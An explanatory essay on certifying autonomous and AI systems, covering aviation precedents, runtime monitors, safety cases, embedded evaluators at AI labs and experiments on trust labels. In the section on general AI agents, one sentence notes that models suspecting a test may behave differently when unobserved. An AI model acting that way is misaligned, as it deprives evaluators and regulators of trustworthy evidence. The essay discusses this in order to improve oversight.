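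The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months. In the revised design, MCAS compares two sensors and activates only once each time the nose rises too high, and pilots can always overpower it. Pilots must also train in a simulator to handle a failure. The FAA changed its requirements for both the aircraft and its pilots, and the new requirements better reflect that safety depends on both.

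Lyons and colleagues described this weakness about a year before the first crash, arguing that civil aviation relies heavily on the human pilot to deal with whatever testing has missed. That policy is reasonable for an airliner with two pilots, if someone checks what the pilots can do, but worse for one operator with ten drones, who may be watching a different drone when an untested situation arises.

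### What changes when a system learns

A neural network that decides whether the ground is clear learns from examples, so it has no list of conditions for testers to work through. Its behaviour depends on millions of numbers that no engineer chose individually. A handful of pictures may be enough to run every line of its code, so the logic tests used for ordinary software are almost no help in predicting whether it will recognise a child in a grey coat.

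The requirements are also hard to write. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) points out that most standards assume engineers can state a system's requirements fully and precisely before it enters service. Engineers can do this for the speed of a winch, but not for recognising a child in a camera image, because nobody can specify exactly which patterns of pixels show a child.

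Some systems also keep learning after they enter service. Lyons and colleagues note that aviation safety rules imply that critical software must always give the same output for the same input. A network that stops learning before its first flight can meet this requirement even though nobody fully understands it, but one that keeps learning cannot, and within a month it may behave differently from the system the regulator approved.

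European regulators have begun with the easier case, AI that works under human supervision. Chance and colleagues describe early guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for machine learning that assists a human. In November 2025 EASA published its first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI, which was open for comment until February 2026. The proposal covered systems that assist people or work with them as a team, but not systems that act without supervision. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the rules to particular branches of aviation.

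The engineering bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been working on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019. It was still a draft when EASA made its proposal. Like DO-178C, it covers the development process, but it also covers the data from which a system learns.

### Dividing the system into layers

Fisher and colleagues propose dividing an autonomous system into three layers, so that regulators can examine each one with methods that suit it. The lowest layer handles reactions, such as keeping a drone level in a gust. The next applies explicit rules, such as giving way to other aircraft. The top layer applies principles when the rules conflict or don't cover the situation. It might decide whether a failing drone should come down in a forbidden field or risk falling on a road.

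Engineers can test reactions in flights and simulations. If the rules are explicit statements in the program, they can also use formal verification, which checks mathematically that the program obeys a rule in every case its model covers. For example, they might prove that a drone never lowers a parcel unless it has concluded that the ground is clear. The principles are hardest to certify because somebody has to decide what they should be before anyone can check that the drone follows them.

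The layers also make it easier to find out why a system acted as it did. Fisher and colleagues compare a car that speeds because it has the limit wrong with one that speeds to avoid an accident. An inspector who looked only at the speed would treat the two cars alike, but they need different corrections.

The proof about the parcel shows that the drone acts correctly on its conclusion, but not that the conclusion is true. If the camera's neural network mistakes a sleeping dog for a doormat, the drone will follow its rule and lower the parcel onto the dog. Layering usefully confines the problem to the part that recognises objects, but regulators still need evidence about that part.

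Chance and colleagues recommend continuous checks during use for systems whose behaviour can change. A simple monitor, which engineers can certify by traditional methods, might watch a learning system and take over when the learning system leaves safe limits. If the learning system made a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the monitor missed one error in 10,000, a dangerous error would get through once in ten million hours. Testers could check the monitor with 30,000 staged errors.

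This again depends on the monitor and the system failing independently, and on the monitor being able to recognise an error. It can easily detect that a drone is too low, but to detect that the drone has overlooked a child, it would need to be better at recognising children than the system it was watching. Chance and colleagues list designing such a monitor as an unresolved problem.

### Testing the person together with the machine

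Lyons and colleagues start with the people who have to use the system. They propose verifying that a system is trustworthy by making its goals, limits and reasoning visible to its designers, testers and operators. People and machine would then go through increasingly difficult scenarios together while testers checked whether the system kept to a set of governing principles. For a delivery drone, the testers might order a quick delivery and move a child-sized dummy under the parcel, to check that the drone stops and that the pilot knew beforehand it would.

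This approach is attractive because it makes the operator's response part of the evidence. Lyons and colleagues would have watched how pilots responded, ideally with all the alarms sounding, rather than assuming what they would do, as Boeing did. But scenarios reveal only the problems that testers thought to include. A pilot who has seen a drone succeed in 20 scenarios may also come to trust it in situations unlike any of those.

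Autonomous spacecraft are even harder to test, because nobody can fully reproduce the conditions of space on Earth. A trial in orbit is expensive, and a collision could scatter debris that hits other spacecraft. Since the 1970s NASA has rated new technology on a readiness scale, which now runs from 1 for a basic idea to 9 for equipment that has worked on a real mission. Hobbs and colleagues propose a scale for autonomous spacecraft that rates trust as well as readiness. They reason that technical maturity isn't enough to judge a system that takes over authority people used to hold.

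They also distinguish several groups whose trust matters, including the engineers who test a system, the operators who decide when to use it and the people who want its results. Engineers might be satisfied with a navigation program while the operators, who would lose the spacecraft if it failed, still insist on approving each manoeuvre. A single readiness score would not show that disagreement.

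Deciding what the trust score should measure is difficult. If it measures how confident people feel, a persuasive salesman could raise it without improving the program. If it measures the evidence for the program's competence, it largely repeats the readiness score. The scale would be most informative if assessors compared people's confidence with the evidence and treated a gap as a sign of overtrust or undertrust.

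### Authority that grows with the record

Operators can also give a system little authority at first and expand it as evidence accumulates. Airlines did this with twin-engine aircraft. For decades, American rules generally kept these aircraft within an hour's flight of an airport in case one engine failed. In 1985 the FAA began to allow suitable aircraft to fly up to two hours away, and in 1988 it raised the limit to three hours.

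To qualify for two hours, an aircraft's engines could shut down no more than about once in 20,000 hours. For three hours, the target was about once in 50,000. Airlines can measure these rates because fifty twin-engine aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, build up 150,000 engine hours in five months.

If the engines fail independently, the chance of losing both is easy to estimate. With two engines that each fail once in 20,000 hours, an aircraft two hours from an airport would lose both about once in 100 million flight hours. With engines that each fail once in 50,000 hours, an aircraft three hours from an airport would lose both about once in 420 million flight hours. The second aircraft is therefore safer, even though it flies farther from an airport.

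Regulators also assumed that the engines would fail independently, so they took steps to keep that assumption true. They discouraged airlines from letting one mechanic do the same job on both engines, since he might make the same mistake twice. Airlines could also lose their permission if engine shutdowns became more frequent.

A drone company could widen its drones' authority in a similar way, from empty car parks to gardens and eventually to busy pavements. But an engine works much the same over an ocean as over land, while a landing system's success in car parks is weak evidence that it will work in gardens. Each extension would need new evidence, gathered in the new setting while a pilot watched closely.

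The pilot's supervision also makes the drones' safety record harder to interpret. Suppose drones make 30,000 landings in gardens without hurting anyone, but the pilot steps in to prevent an accident on six of them. The clean record alone wouldn't justify removing the pilot, because without him the drones would have had about one accident in every 5,000 landings. A company that plans to reduce supervision therefore has to count the pilot's interventions and work out which were necessary.

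### General AI agents

An agent that can write software, send messages and spend money has no stated use narrow enough for this kind of certification. Engineers can list the ways an elevator may fail, but they can't list everything that could go wrong when an agent follows an arbitrary instruction. Developers have adopted parts of the procedure instead.

One of them is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Chance and colleagues mention UL 4600, a standard that guides the writing of safety cases for fully automated vehicles. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases for its models and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. These stages resemble the gradual extension of authority to twin-engine aircraft.

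A safety case lets its author choose evidence that suits the system, which is useful when no standard test exists. It also lets the author overlook a hazard, as Boeing did, so someone else must read it critically. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). These organisations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

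The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right, because an examiner represents a regulator that can penalise the bank, while METR can only publish what it finds. Neither company's assessors can refuse permission to release a model, which is the central power of an aviation regulator. But their access addresses a weakness of ordinary product testing, because they can see both the finished model and how the company reached its conclusions.

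Models that suspect a test weaken the inference from test to use, since they may behave differently when they think nobody is checking.

### What labels do to consumers' trust

Even a perfect test is of little use to an operator who never learns the result or misunderstands it. Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems*, treat trustworthiness as both the system's ability to do what its makers intended and people's ability to assess whether it does. They report that researchers have better measures for the first than for the second.

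A label is the simplest attempt to help people assess a system. Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, asked 302 people in Switzerland how much they would trust AI in imaginary situations, before and after hearing that it had earned a label. They used a real label, the Digital Trust Label, for which independent auditors check 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users.

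On a scale from 0 to 100, average trust rose from 49 to 58 in high-stakes situations, such as medical diagnosis, and from 67 to 73 in low-stakes ones, such as choosing music. The same people gave both ratings within a few minutes, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected. The foundation behind the label paid a small part of the study's costs.

The label did not include a measure of accuracy, and some of the 12 other people interviewed worried that this could lead to "blind trust". Their worry was reasonable, because a diagnostic system might encrypt its patients' data perfectly and still miss half the tumours, and a patient who saw the label could easily take it as evidence that the system detects tumours well.

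*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals had no general effect on people's trust in AI systems, but did increase trust among people who trusted the institution that issued them. This makes sense, since someone who accepts a seal relies on the issuer's judgement instead of their own. Of the kinds of seal in the study, the ones that verified the system were the ones participants understood least but wanted most.

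People disagree about who should issue certifications. Nearly half of Scharowski's participants named the government, over a third named a non-governmental organisation and only 5% named a company. The people interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) were more divided. One wanted a central body so that companies couldn't invent their own labels, while another liked the idea of checking the system against the certification framework himself.

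Three later experiments found larger effects than Wischnewski and colleagues had. Participants imagined applying for a job through a fictional AI system called MyJob. Some saw a label and learned that a panel of experts had checked the system against European criteria. In the first experiment, with 128 people, the label raised trust by nearly one point on a seven-point scale. In the second, with 232 people, a label that listed the criteria raised trust more than one that didn't. Both labels also made people more willing to use the system. The description of the issuer may explain why these labels worked when Wischnewski's seals generally did not, but the experiments did not test this.

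In the third experiment, 846 people, nearly all in Britain, each rated two systems. The experiment also tested whether a label on one system would affect trust in another. The table shows how much they trusted each system's ability, out of 7.

| System | Group that saw one label | Group that saw no labels |
|---|---|---|
| Job applications or music (labelled for the first group only) | 5.1 | 4.3 |
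| University applications or television (never labelled) | 3.9 | 4.2 |

People who also saw a labelled system judged the unlabelled one less capable, though its description was the same. The lower trust would have been justified if the system had failed an audit. But a system may lack a label because its makers have not applied for one, and in that case the label on a rival product would cause undertrust. The cause of the difference isn't entirely clear, since half the participants rated the unlabelled system before they saw the labelled one.

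The label's effect did not differ significantly with the stakes in this experiment, whereas Scharowski and colleagues found a larger effect when stakes were high. Their participants initially trusted the high-stakes systems much less, which left more room for trust to rise.

### Graded labels

A simple seal is either present or absent, so a consumer cannot tell whether a product without one failed or was never examined. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, tested a traffic-light label. One hundred people rated imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants that carried a red, yellow or green light, or no label.

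People's trust in a product closely tracked its grade, as did their willingness to use it and to pay more for it. Advertising slogans made no difference. People who knew more about AI reacted more strongly to the labels, trusting green products more and red ones less. People trusted unlabelled products about as much as yellow ones.

Pfeuffer calls this last result a bias, but it may be sensible. Somebody who knows nothing about a fridge has no reason to think it much better or worse than average. Treating unlabelled products as average would become a mistake once all good manufacturers had obtained green lights, because a missing label would then be informative.

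The experiment also shows how much power the issuer would have, because people followed the lights even though Pfeuffer assigned them to the products at random and gave no thresholds for the grades. An accurate grade would therefore probably improve calibration, but an inaccurate one would mislead people just as effectively.

### Certificates after the first failure

In all these experiments, people rated systems they had never used, so the results cannot show how long a certificate affects trust. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises an online experiment that tested this by having 644 people use an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Some learned that the system was certified, and its reliability varied.

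People trusted a certified system somewhat more than an uncertified one before using it (3.5 against 3.2) and were slightly less vigilant. After they had used it, the system's reliability was the main influence on both trust and vigilance, and the certificate had no direct effect on either. So people treated the certificate as a substitute for experience and stopped relying on it once they had used the system themselves.

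The certificate still lowered trust indirectly when the system performed badly, because people had expected more of a certified system and were more disappointed by its errors. That may be a useful correction if the certificate was misleading. But a regulator that certifies a system with a known error rate should state the rate, or operators may take ordinary errors as evidence that the certificate is worthless.

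OwnYourAI also reports that certification helped people follow correct advice more often when the system was unreliable. It does not report how certification affected how often they followed wrong advice, so the result could mean that people became better at judging the advice or merely more willing to accept it.

### What a certificate could tell a drone pilot

All of these participants were consumers or members of the public, not trained operators who would have to supervise the certified system at work. A fighter or drone pilot also gets a manual, training and stories from colleagues, and soon has a record of flights to judge the system by. The certificate alone may therefore have a smaller effect on operators than on consumers. The effect could also be larger if their employer cites the certificate whenever they complain about the system.

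Operators also need different information from shoppers. A single grade may be enough for a shopper, who decides once whether to buy a fridge. The drone pilot decides many times a day whether to rely on the landing software, which is much less accurate in fog. If its certificate gave only the average accuracy, he might rely on the software in any weather. If the certificate approved the software only for clear weather, he would know to judge foggy landings himself.

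An experiment could compare the two certificates by having working pilots supervise the same simulated drones. Some would learn only that a regulator had approved the software, and others would also learn the conditions of the approval and how the software performed outside them. The researchers would record how often each group took over in clear weather and in fog, then repeat the test after several months. If the detailed certificate helped only in the first week, the company could get the same benefit from a good training course. If it still helped after months of flying, pilots would be using it to judge conditions they seldom met.
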